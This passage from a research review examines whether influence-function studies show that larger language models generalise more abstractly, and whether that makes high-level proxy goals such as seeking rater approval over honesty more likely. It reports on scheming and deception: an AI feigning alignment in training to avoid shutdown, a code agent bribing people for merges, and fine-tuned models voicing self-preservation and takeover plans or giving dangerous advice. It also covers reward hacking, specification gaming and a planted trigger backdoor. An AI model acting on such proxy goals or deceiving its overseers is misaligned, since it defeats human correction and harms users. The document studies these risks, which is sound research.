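Some of the figures are fragile. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the models' preferences for sentence length, the result for reflexives rose from 30 to 46 per cent, and the result for words like "anymore" fell from 51 to 28 per cent. The second change rests on only 33 test pairs before the adjustment and 8 after it. The filter for word order after "which" was also unreliable. In a check by hand, only 62 per cent of the sentences it selected had the construction, and the filter missed 38 per cent of the sentences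 that had it.

Individual facts were hard to isolate. In the Wikipedia model, 398 facts survived the removal of their supporting sentences and 261 did not. After removal, the model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could lead the model to give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Whatever the cause, similar side effects probably also account for some of the 261 losses, and influence functions could not be expected to trace those losses to a supporting sentence.

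The researchers' ranking method is also relevant to the Anthropic study. They subtracted each training text's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels out whatever the two sentences have in common. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" and "which", but found far fewer of the right texts for reflexives and words like "anymore".

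Grosse and colleagues used the ordinary ranking because an assistant's refusal to be shut down has no incorrect version to compare it with. A text at the top of their lists may therefore match any feature of the answer, including its tone or format, and not just the one a reader is interested in. Concept Influence, a later method, is meant to reduce this problem by scoring texts against a chosen concept instead of a model's wording.

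### What else the scores find

Most of the other texts in the top ten were still relevant to the construction. For "the boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee", which also has a pronoun that agrees with the subject. For words like "anymore", related sentences included some with only a negation and some with only such a word.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten texts named only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19 per cent named both. A smaller share contained the relation without the right answer, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany. About 22 per cent were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to their method's scaling of every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

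It is less certain whether the related sentences taught the model anything. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences with the target property and retrained the model, but they did not do the same with the related sentences, which they judged relevant on grammatical grounds.

Other experiments they cite give mixed results on whether models can learn from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data and found that models could still learn the construction from similar ones. Oba and colleagues (2024) used invented words and found that models learned a rule from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Removing the related sentences and retraining would directly test whether the high scores are correct.

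The first doubt is therefore partly resolved. In small models, influence functions find relevant texts far better than chance, but a text's high rank does not show which of its features mattered. The scores have also not been shown to work as well in models with billions of parameters, where checking them by retraining on altered pretraining data is very expensive.

### Fewer exact matches with more training

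The experiment also produced a trend similar to Anthropic's. With small amounts of training data, most of the training texts ranked most influential for reflexives contained reflexives, but as the data increased, related constructions replaced some of them. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this fits earlier reports of more abstract influence at larger scale.

The next table shows how many of the top texts had the target property. The counts seem to cover ten texts for each of 1,000 test pairs, or 100 pairs for words like "anymore".

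| Training tokens | Parameters | Reflexives | "There" | "Which" | Words like "anymore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 125 million | 7,279 | 6,666 | 3,187 | 233 |
| 130 million | 125 million | 7,361 | 7,560 | 4,086 | 216 |
| 1.3 billion | 125 million | 5,019 | 7,575 | 4,302 | 326 |
| 5.6 billion | 356 million | 4,448 | 7,722 | 4,197 | 310 |

The paper does not separate the effects of data and model size, but the counts allow a rough separation. Four-fifths of the fall for reflexives came between 130 million and 1.3 billion tokens, while the number of parameters stayed the same. The data and the model grew together only in the last step, when the fall was much smaller. The shift in this experiment therefore came mostly from more training rather than a larger model.

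The models' accuracy suggests a plausible but untested explanation. After training on 68 million tokens, the model chose the right reflexive 58 per cent of the time, and removing all reflexives from its training data raised this to 62 per cent. It had hardly learned the rule, so a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" had little to strengthen. The gradient for "himself" may have reflected little more than how common the word is, in which case other sentences with "himself" would score highest. After 1.3 billion tokens, accuracy reached 75 per cent, and the same gradient could also have reflected agreement between a pronoun and its subject.

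The result is weak evidence of a general trend. The other three constructions showed no such fall, and for "there" the count rose. All the models were much smaller than the smallest in the Anthropic study. The researchers also used only one random seed for each amount of data, so the results do not show how much they would change with different initial parameters or other random choices in training.

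### Disagreement between attribution methods

If the trend were purely a property of the models, different attribution methods should detect it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that methods often disagree about which texts matter. They fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and compared 12 methods on 1,000 texts for each combination of model and dataset. Some methods used gradients and some used the model's internal states. Others measured similarity with a separate embedding model, which turns a text's meaning into a list of numbers, or counted shared words.

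Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. The researchers also used one method's scores to predict which of two texts another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65 per cent only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings.

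Even two gradient-based methods can conflict. Influence functions with a curvature term had almost no average correlation with plain gradient similarity, yet scores from either method could be used to predict which of two texts the other ranked higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that the methods agree on the relative importance of texts. But their predictor uses only the difference between one method's two scores and is fitted separately for each query, so it can only keep that method's order or reverse it. High accuracy with near-zero average correlation would therefore mean that the methods agree on some queries and give roughly opposite rankings on others. If so, including curvature could change which texts rank highest.

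The researchers also inspected 60 pairs of methods and datasets by hand. Word search often matched repeated instructions in the prompts. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped texts with the same structure or type of answer, even when they shared few keywords. Some of these groups combined refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the date when the model's knowledge ends. The topics differ, but in both cases the model gives a set response instead of working on a task. A reader could call this similarity an abstract relation or a shared format, and the scores do not show which description is right.

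Agreement between the methods changed little from one base model to another, which bears indirectly on the Anthropic trend. If the texts that influence larger models are related more by meaning and less by shared words, gradient-based rankings should agree more with embedding-based rankings and less with word search as models grow. Schoenegger and Roth report no such pattern, but they did not set out to test for it. Their models had also already been pretrained on huge corpora, so even the smallest may have been past the stage at which word matching dominates. In addition, their measures compare whole rankings, while the Anthropic trend concerns the few texts at the top.

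Researchers could run the same comparison on models like those in the Anthropic study, measuring at each size how closely the top-ranked training texts match the query in wording and in meaning. If the trend appeared with several kinds of attribution method, it would be much harder to dismiss as a product of EK-FAC.

### What a large model has left to learn

Even if the scores are accurate for each model, they may change with size because large models have already learned most of what they can from shared words. Yu and colleagues showed that the gradient for a token includes a factor of one minus its probability, so confidently predicted tokens have little influence. A larger model predicts common phrases more confidently, so texts that share phrases with the query would rank lower even if thematic texts had no more influence than in a smaller model.

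An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one text shares a phrase with the query, a link of strength 10, and another shares only its theme, a link of strength 2. The small model gives the tokens of the shared phrase a probability of 0.5, and the large model gives them 0.95. The tokens that carry the theme are hard for both models to predict, with probabilities of 0.1 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one.

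| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the shared phrase | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Text with the shared theme | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The thematic text moves to the top of the ranking in the large model, although its score falls slightly. The large model may still depend on the phrase, which it learned earlier in training.

The result for reflexives supports this explanation, because exact matches became rarer when a model of the same size was trained on more data. Two other results count against it, because they show that learned wording does not always disappear from the lists. For famous quotations, exact matches stayed at the top in every Anthropic model examined, including large ones that must have known the passages well. In the study by Chang and colleagues, more training moved texts that state a fact up the ranking, even though such texts share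 more words with the query.

Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a finished small model with a checkpoint of a large model that has the same loss. If the two models' lists of influential training examples were equally word-based, the trend would depend on how much a model has learned rather than on its size. If the large model's list were already more thematic, size would matter even at equal loss.

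A positive result would mean that the lists are poor evidence of where a large model's answers originally came from. The trend would still matter for fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model, because the lists would still indicate what that model learns from further text.

### Coarser approximations in the largest model

The method also differed between model sizes, since Grosse and colleagues divided the curvature matrices into blocks only for the largest model. If this cruder calculation favoured texts related by theme, it could produce part of the trend.

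One possible mechanism is that the approximation underestimates the curvature in topic-related directions and so overstates the influence of texts on the same topic. Nobody seems to have shown that dividing the matrices does this.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide some evidence on how much approximations matter. In their largest model, adding the eigenvalue correction to K-FAC made almost no difference, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But when they ignored curvature altogether, the share of top texts with reflexives fell from 30 to 12 per cent, and the share with "there" fell from 86 to 77 per cent. A cruder method can therefore find fewer exact matches in the same model, which is consistent with the rival explanation.

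They also tested query batching, the scheme that Grosse and colleagues used to scan unfiltered text. Its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from two other ways of applying K-FAC, but Grosse and colleagues had found the effect of compression negligible. The newer check used just 16 test pairs per construction, and the other two schemes compress the gradients differently, so it does not show which rankings were wrong. Batching also found the target property nearly as often as the best scheme, within 6 percentage points. The choice of scheme may therefore affect which texts rank highest more than it affects their general character.

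Two of the Anthropic results are hard to explain by cruder curvature estimates. In the smallest model, leaving out the curvature term gave texts with no noticeable relation to the query, rather than thematically related ones. Influence on translated queries also rose gradually across all four models, although only the largest had its matrices divided. The division could have exaggerated the last increase but cannot have caused the earlier ones. A direct test would be to divide the matrices in the smallest model too and read the new top texts. If they shared themes with the query rather than words, much of the contrast between the small and large models would be a product of the method.

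### Discarded texts and chosen examples

Grosse and colleagues set aside texts as spurious when nearly all the influence came from a few tokens. This rule could hide surface matches, since a shared phrase is often only a few tokens long. If it removed more of these matches from the large model's lists than from the small model's, the large model would look more abstract than it is.

The crowdworker tables, which include the discarded texts, do show more exceptions to the trend. But the rule left many surface matches in the small model's lists. The share of texts discarded at each model size would show whether the rule affected some sizes more than others, and restoring those texts to the rankings would show whether the trend depends on the rule.

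The choice of printed examples raises a similar concern. For the hair-clips and binary search queries, the text that the researchers printed for the largest model was not the top-ranked one, and a reader cannot tell from one selected text how typical it is. This objection is fair for those two examples, but it does not apply to the shutdown query or the one about the Canadian prime minister, where the comparison covers at least the top ten texts. The objection would be stronger if complete lists for the other queries showed no difference between model sizes.

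### One training run for each size

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing a single text can matter less than the random differences between two training runs on the same data. The reflexives experiment shows how large such differences can be. Sindlinger and colleagues gave the full model and the model trained without reflexives the same initial parameters but shuffled their data separately. With 68 million tokens, the filtered model got 276 answers wrong that the full model got right, and 312 right that the full model got wrong. Most of those changes were probably random. With 5.6 billion tokens, the counts were 354 and 103, so removing reflexives had a clear effect, but randomness probably still affected many individual answers.

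The Anthropic comparison has one model of each size, so some of the differences between lists could come from chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the translation test, where influence rose with each increase in model size. If size had no effect, four results in random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of rising at every step. The result is suggestive, but the test used only two queries. The same reasoning can't be applied to the English lists, because the paper gives no measure of how abstract they are.

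Training several models of each size with different seeds would show how much the lists vary by chance. For the trend to hold, the lists would have to differ more in abstraction between sizes than between seeds. The texts could change from run to run without affecting the result, as long as large models kept drawing on thematically related texts and small ones on texts with shared words.

### The lack of a blind rating

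The judgement that one list is more abstract than another came mainly from researchers who knew which model had produced each list. The crowdworkers did not rate how abstract the links were, and some of their far-fetched suggestions showed that a person who expects a connection can usually find one. To a reader thinking about survival, a text about a man dying in a desert seems related to an AI's refusal to be shut down, but the same reader might also find a related theme in a random short story.

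The translation test avoids this problem because it needs no reader, and it supports the same conclusion as the lists. Shared words are easy to verify, so there is little doubt that the small model's lists contain them. It is less certain that the large model's texts share a theme with the query more often than unrelated texts would.

In a blind test, raters who didn't know the model's size would score each pair of query and text separately for shared wording and shared meaning. The test would also need random texts and texts found by word search, to show how often raters see a theme in texts chosen without the model. If the large model's texts scored no higher for meaning than random ones, the apparent themes would come from the readers. If they scored clearly higher than both the random texts and the small model's texts, the objection that readers supply the themes would fail. A first version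 would need no new training runs, because the top ten texts for the shutdown query are already published for both the smallest and the largest model.

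## What makes a proxy goal high-level, and whether attribution evidence reaches goals

Even if a blind test confirmed that larger models' answers draw on more abstractly related texts, it would not show what goals those models pursue. Applying the result to proxy goals requires a definition of a learned goal and a way to tell an abstract goal from a superficial one. The clearest experiments on learned goals come from simple video games.

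### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

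This is goal misgeneralisation: the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it pursues something other than the intended goal. The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Under the first explanation, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward *R*, and under the second, it comes from a device *d* that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. The terms η are the prior probabilities of each reward and each device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in the new situation, the agent earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

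Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralisation in a way that also covers systems trained without rewards, such as pretrained language models. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief fine-tuning, can make it perform the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent only with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

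One of their examples shows the difference between losing an ability and misdirecting it. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of capability. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner competently, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

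A success rate can hide this difference. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication of the CoinRun experiment, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Without the baseline, the trained agent's rate might look like partial success. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran right past it, so its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

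### From surface cues to abstract properties

A proxy goal's level can be defined by the changes under which the system keeps pursuing the same thing. As Shah and colleagues use "pursuing", the system's actions may change as long as it still performs the same task well.

The CoinRun agent's goal of moving right is low-level because it depends on a direction on the screen, although it survived changes in the layout of the levels. In a mirrored level, with the coin at the left-hand end, moving right would take the agent away from the coin, while an agent that looked for coins would have no difficulty. Even in this simple game, Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" described the behaviour better than "head for the tall wall at the end of each level".

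Language models can learn higher-level proxies. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each example expression had two unknown letters, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values. It did well with one or three unknowns, but when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. This goal applies regardless of the letters, the numbers and the number of unknowns.

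Shah and colleagues describe a still higher-level proxy in a hypothetical story about an AI that writes changes to software. Human programmers accept a change by clicking a "merge" button, and the AI comes to pursue those clicks. At first, the best way to get them is to write useful code. Later, the AI is capable enough to steal money and bribe people to click. Its goal is still the same, although almost everything it does has changed. Shah and colleagues call the details of the story quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome.

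This definition resembles the one for an abstract relation between a training text and a query, which still holds when the wording or language changes. In both cases, the test is to change the surface details and see what stays the same.

### An assistant rated for honesty

Suppose developers fine-tune an assistant on human ratings because they want it to be honest. In most training conversations, an honest answer admits uncertainty, agrees with a well-informed rater and earns a high rating. Four goals would then fit most of the ratings: using cautious phrases, agreeing with the rater, earning high ratings, and being honest. For each pair of goals, the table gives a situation in which they lead to different behaviours. The last column lists the behaviours in the same order as the goals.

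| Goals | Situation that separates them | Behaviour under each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious phrases / agreement | A rater is certain of a view and asks for a plain yes or no | "That may be right" / "Yes" |
| Cautious phrases / high ratings | New instructions tell raters to mark down hedging | Keeps hedging / stops hedging |
| Cautious phrases / honesty | A user asks what 7 × 8 is | "I could be wrong, but perhaps 56" / "56" |
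| Agreement / high ratings | A rater states a false view as a test and rewards corrections | Agrees / corrects the rater |
| Agreement / honesty | A rater sincerely believes something false | Agrees / corrects the rater |
| High ratings / honesty | A rater wants a source for a claim, cannot check it, and dislikes "I don't know" | Invents a source / admits that it knows of none |

Using cautious phrases is the lowest-level goal of the four. An assistant that had learned to repeat certain English phrases would have nothing to repeat in Korean. The goal of agreeing with the rater still applies in Korean, but only if the rater has expressed a view. The goal of gaining high ratings still applies even if raters' preferences change, because the assistant can adapt its answers. Honesty does too, because an honest answer does not depend on what raters like. Gaining high ratings and being honest are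 both high-level goals, so the level of a goal does not show whether it is the intended one.

Some of these situations separate one pair of goals but not another. If a rater believes something false and dislikes being corrected, an assistant that seeks high ratings and one that seeks agreement will both agree with the rater. Telling these two apart requires a rater who rewards corrections.

The definition by Shah and colleagues adds a check for capability. An assistant may invent a source because it cannot tell real sources from invented ones, which would be a failure of capability. But if a small change to the prompt makes it admit that it knows of no source, it is capable of honesty in that situation, and the invention is better evidence of a proxy goal.

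### The cost of exceptions

If raters reward honesty every time, "be honest" and "gain high ratings" fit the ratings equally well. But real raters make mistakes, and those mistakes can favour one goal over the other. Suppose raters choose between an honest and a dishonest answer 1,000 times, and choose the dishonest one 50 times. We can compare the goals by counting the bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to describe all 1,000 ratings with each goal. Each description has to state the goal and list every rating that does not fit it.

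There are about 9.5 × 10⁸⁴ ways to pick 50 ratings out of 1,000, so a list that identifies the exceptions to "be honest" takes

$$\log_2\binom{1000}{50}\approx 282\ \text{bits}$$

Whether "gain high ratings" needs such a list depends on why the raters chose the dishonest answers. If they all had the same reason, such as preferring a confident made-up answer when they could not check the facts, then a goal of gaining high ratings, combined with knowledge of this habit, fits all 1,000 ratings. But if the raters clicked the wrong button at random, knowing their habits does not help, and both goals need the list.

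| Description of the ratings | Bits for exceptions if the 50 share a cause | Bits for exceptions if the 50 are random |
|---|---|---|
| "Gain high ratings" | 0 | 282 |
| "Be honest" | 282 | 282 |
| "Be honest, except when the rater cannot check" | 0 | 282 |

The last row shows that 282 bits overstates the advantage of "gain high ratings" when the mistakes share a cause, because a model could then learn honesty with one exception, which adds only the length of the extra clause. If that clause took 30 bits, for example, the advantage would be at most 30 bits.

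What the model already knows also matters. "Gain high ratings" has no exceptions in the first column only because the model can predict what raters will do. A model that learned enough about human raters during pretraining needs no extra bits to do this. If it has to learn this from the ratings instead, that takes roughly as many bits as the exception clause, and the advantage largely disappears.

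The exceptions count against honesty even if the model does not memorise them. If it gave the honest answer a 95 per cent chance of winning each time and treated the rest as noise, its total loss over the 1,000 choices would be about 286 bits, almost the same as the length of the list. With 10,000 ratings and the same share of mistakes, the list would grow to about 2,860 bits, while a clause stating the common cause would stay the same length.

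Real ratings may well fall between the two cases. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI assistant trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. It might have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then applied that goal to a harmful one. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, and that some raters preferred the harmful answer while others didn't.

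The distinction affects what the failure is called. Shah and colleagues reserve "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. Feedback that rewards the wrong answer leads to specification gaming, in which a system does what the flawed feedback rewards. The 50 dishonest choices fall under specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two problems can occur together. In the honesty example, flawed ratings could give a rating-seeking goal an advantage, and the assistant could then pursue that goal in situations no rater had seen.

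### Does training favour short descriptions?

The calculation predicts what a model will learn only if we assume that training tends to find the goal with the shortest total description. Langosco and colleagues expect that learned proxies will often be simpler than the intended goal, or use features that the model picks up more easily. They cite earlier research for this, but their experiments do not measure description length.

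Taken literally, the assumption would make the result almost certain. If each extra bit halved the chance that training found a goal, a goal only 10 bits shorter than another would be about 1,000 times as likely to be found. Experiments with game-playing agents do not show such a strict preference for goals that fit every case.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game where agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, even though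 this meant collecting fewer apples. They had never been rewarded for collecting a shield, and their training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart.

In CoinRun, by contrast, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. A few informative examples were enough to change the goal most agents learned, so 50 consistent mistakes in 1,000 ratings could plausibly do the same. It is not known whether ratings of a language model behave more like the coins or the cheese.

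A deeper weakness is that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. "Go to the yellow thing" is no shorter in English than "go to the line", so the preference must come from how the agent processes images. For an assistant, the relevant language consists of the concepts it acquired in pretraining. "Honesty" and "high ratings" may both be short in that language, but we can't tell how long either is from the English words.

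The calculation also leaves out how often a goal gives the model something to learn from. Langosco and colleagues compare proxies to human desires for food and love. Evolution selected for reproduction, but eating provides feedback far more often than having a child. A goal with a longer description could therefore be easier to learn if it applied more often.

### Three gaps between influence scores and goals

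An influence score explains the probability of a particular completion. Three things stand between that and a conclusion about what a system pursues.

A pretrained model can predict the writing of people who pursue a goal without pursuing that goal itself. It learns to continue text by honest people, flatterers and liars. If it can represent flattery abstractly, it will be better at predicting what a flatterer writes next, but it may have no tendency to flatter anyone. To identify a system's goal, we need to see how it behaves across situations, especially those where two possible goals lead to different behaviour. An attribution study that explains one polite answer to one rater cannot show whether the assistant would also flatter a rater who rewards criticism.

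Goals are easier to separate from abilities in games. Langosco and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between knowing how the environment works and knowing what earns reward. They consider it difficult to draw when a model learns from examples of correct outputs, as a language model does in pretraining. More abstract influential texts may therefore reflect better knowledge of the world, with no change in goals.

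Better knowledge can also reduce one kind of failure while making the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them with an internal reward model. More accurate predictions would make the agent less likely to act incompetently. But if the reward model were biased, they could worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong goal. The paper introduces the broader term "internally-represented goals" to cover both explicit reward models and representations with a similar role in systems that do not plan this way. Influence scores for ordinary text do not show whether a model has such a representation.

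The main studies used pretrained models, but the ratings that might create a goal of gaining approval come later, in fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues also traced their models' answers only to pretraining texts.

Grosse and colleagues explain why fine-tuning is harder to analyse. It adjusts a very large number of parameters on relatively little data, so many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Which setting the model ends up with depends heavily on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. The optimiser has an implicit bias towards some solutions even though the data do not require them, and influence functions do not model this bias. In a fine-tuned language model, the bias is also more than a general preference for something like smoothness, because it results from "a complex body of information absorbed during pretraining".

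Influence functions leave out implicit bias, which is a serious problem for studying proxy goals. If honesty and approval fit the same ratings, the implicit bias, rather than the data, determines which goal the model learns. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their account of goal misgeneralisation shows that either goal could result, but not which one will. They suggest studying implicit biases to find out, and call for research on how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale.

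**A model's stated goals may not be its real ones.** The assistant's stated wish to go on existing, for example, may have been mere imitation. A model may also have a goal it doesn't state. An assistant that sought high ratings would probably say its goal was to be honest, because raters would like that answer. An honest assistant would say the same. If researchers traced the sentence "I try to be honest" back to the training data for both assistants, they might find the same texts about honesty.

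Shah and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which an AI knows that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves exactly like a system with the intended goal throughout training. A list of the texts that influenced its answers in training would not by itself distinguish the two, because both would give the same answers.

### Tracing behaviour to concepts

A newer method, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), narrows the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. It scores fine-tuning examples by their effect on a concept inside the model, because a score for a single answer can be biased towards syntax and shared words when a researcher may want to explain a broader behaviour such as flattery.

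At each layer, a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Earlier research had found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. For a direction **v** and the activations **a**(*x*) produced by a text *x*, the strength of the concept is

$$f_{\mathbf v}(x)=\mathbf v^{\top}\mathbf a(x)$$

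The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary influence functions, with *f*<sub>**v**</sub> in place of the log-probability of a completion. The score estimates how much giving a fine-tuning example more weight would strengthen the concept when the model processes the text. Kowal and colleagues also use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature, but mostly apply it to the attention layers, which Grosse and colleagues treated as fixed.

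In one example, a user asked a fine-tuned model how to take revenge, and it recommended buying a weapon. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Kowal and colleagues grouped the fine-tuning examples by shared features in another model's activations and looked for the most influential groups. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while the concept-based scores favoured historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

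To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets: opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were sound and half were flawed. Fine-tuning on such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow flawed task becomes broadly harmful. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, and fine-tuned the model again. A language model then rated the new model's answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

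Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. In some cases, training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent made a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With the code examples, the full dataset produced a score of about 1, and a selected subset produced a score roughly ten times higher. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence found the responsible examples better than ordinary influence functions did in all four datasets, for both traits.

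For sycophancy in that model, however, a method that needs less computation did better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice. It compares the activations for a training answer with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt, and measures the difference along the concept's direction. An even simpler method, the vector filter, measures only how strongly a training text activates the concept. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, but sometimes failed completely to find the flawed mathematics examples that made a model more "evil".

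The vector filter also did best on real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all of these conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 per cent that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8.

Retraining in these experiments confirmed that the selected examples changed the model's behaviour, which the Anthropic study could not confirm. The experiments do not answer the objection about implicit bias. The scores identify examples that strengthen a trait in a particular fine-tuned model, but do not explain why training produced this trait rather than another that fitted the data equally well. They also do not trace the trait back to pretraining texts.

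There is also still a gap between what a model writes and what its goals are. The judge rated what the models wrote, and a direction for sycophancy does not distinguish an assistant that seeks agreement from one that seeks high ratings, because both would flatter the user in most conversations. To distinguish them, attribution to concepts would have to use situations like those in the honesty table, where the two goals lead to different answers.

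Researchers also normally have to choose the concept in advance, which is a problem if they do not know what proxy a model has learned. Kowal and colleagues tested a way to avoid this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that they had fine-tuned to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. By comparing the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, they found new features without knowing the trigger. They then used these features to rank the training examples, and almost all of the top ten were examples of the planted behaviour. A goal that emerged from thousands of ordinary ratings would probably be much harder to isolate.

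None of the experiments compares the same concept across model sizes, and Kowal and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. It is therefore unknown whether fine-tuning examples affect more abstract concepts in larger models, as the trend in pretraining texts might suggest.

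## The case that abstract generalisation makes high-level proxy goals more likely

The argument that more abstract generalisation makes high-level proxy goals more likely has four premises:

1. Larger models learn through more abstract features of their training data, such as theme or procedure rather than wording.
2. The training signal is imperfect, and some abstract feature other than the intended one fits it.
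3. Where the two features part, training rewards the one that predicts the signal.
4. A goal based on that feature survives tests that vary only surface details, so developers do not notice it.

A model too small to represent approval could not adopt it as a goal. It might instead learn to repeat cautious phrases, and testing it in another language would reveal this. A larger model could learn to seek approval and would pass the same test.

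Attribution studies support only the premise about abstract features, and that support is limited to pretraining and to changes such as rewording and translation. Influence scores provide no evidence on whether raters make mistakes, which of two features those mistakes favour, or what a developer's tests would catch.

The claims about the training signal come from a different literature. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, considers a company that uses human feedback to train one powerful neural network on many difficult tasks, from software development to novel-writing. She regards this as the most straightforward route to transformative AI and argues that, without specific countermeasures, it would probably lead to an AI takeover. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the more modest claim that, when the evaluator is imperfect, a model can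 learn to target whatever consistently earns reward, even if that only weakly tracks the developers' objective.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that fine-tuning can teach a language model something much broader than its task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, then asking it about unrelated subjects. The model's answers expressed a willingness to kill people, a desire to preserve itself, and plans to take over the world. Answers from a version fine-tuned on secure code did not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the insecure-code model also advised users to electrocute themselves.

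The original misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". When DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but when it had been trained on insecure code, it wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the GPT-4o experiment. The version trained on insecure code scored 13 percentage points worse than the original model on their test and 23 points worse on a test of deception.

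The training examples contain only code and the test sentences contain none, so shared wording cannot explain the spread. The secure-code version rules out programming as the cause, whether as a topic or a format. The remaining difference is that insecure code harms the person who asked for it, without any warning. Something more general than the omission of a particular security check must have changed, because learning only that omission would hardly affect what a model wrote about a betrayal.

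Fine-tuning may cause that change by weakening an abstract feature that safety training had strengthened, without giving the model a new goal. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), which they interpret as erosion of earlier safety training.

### Misalignment after learned cheating

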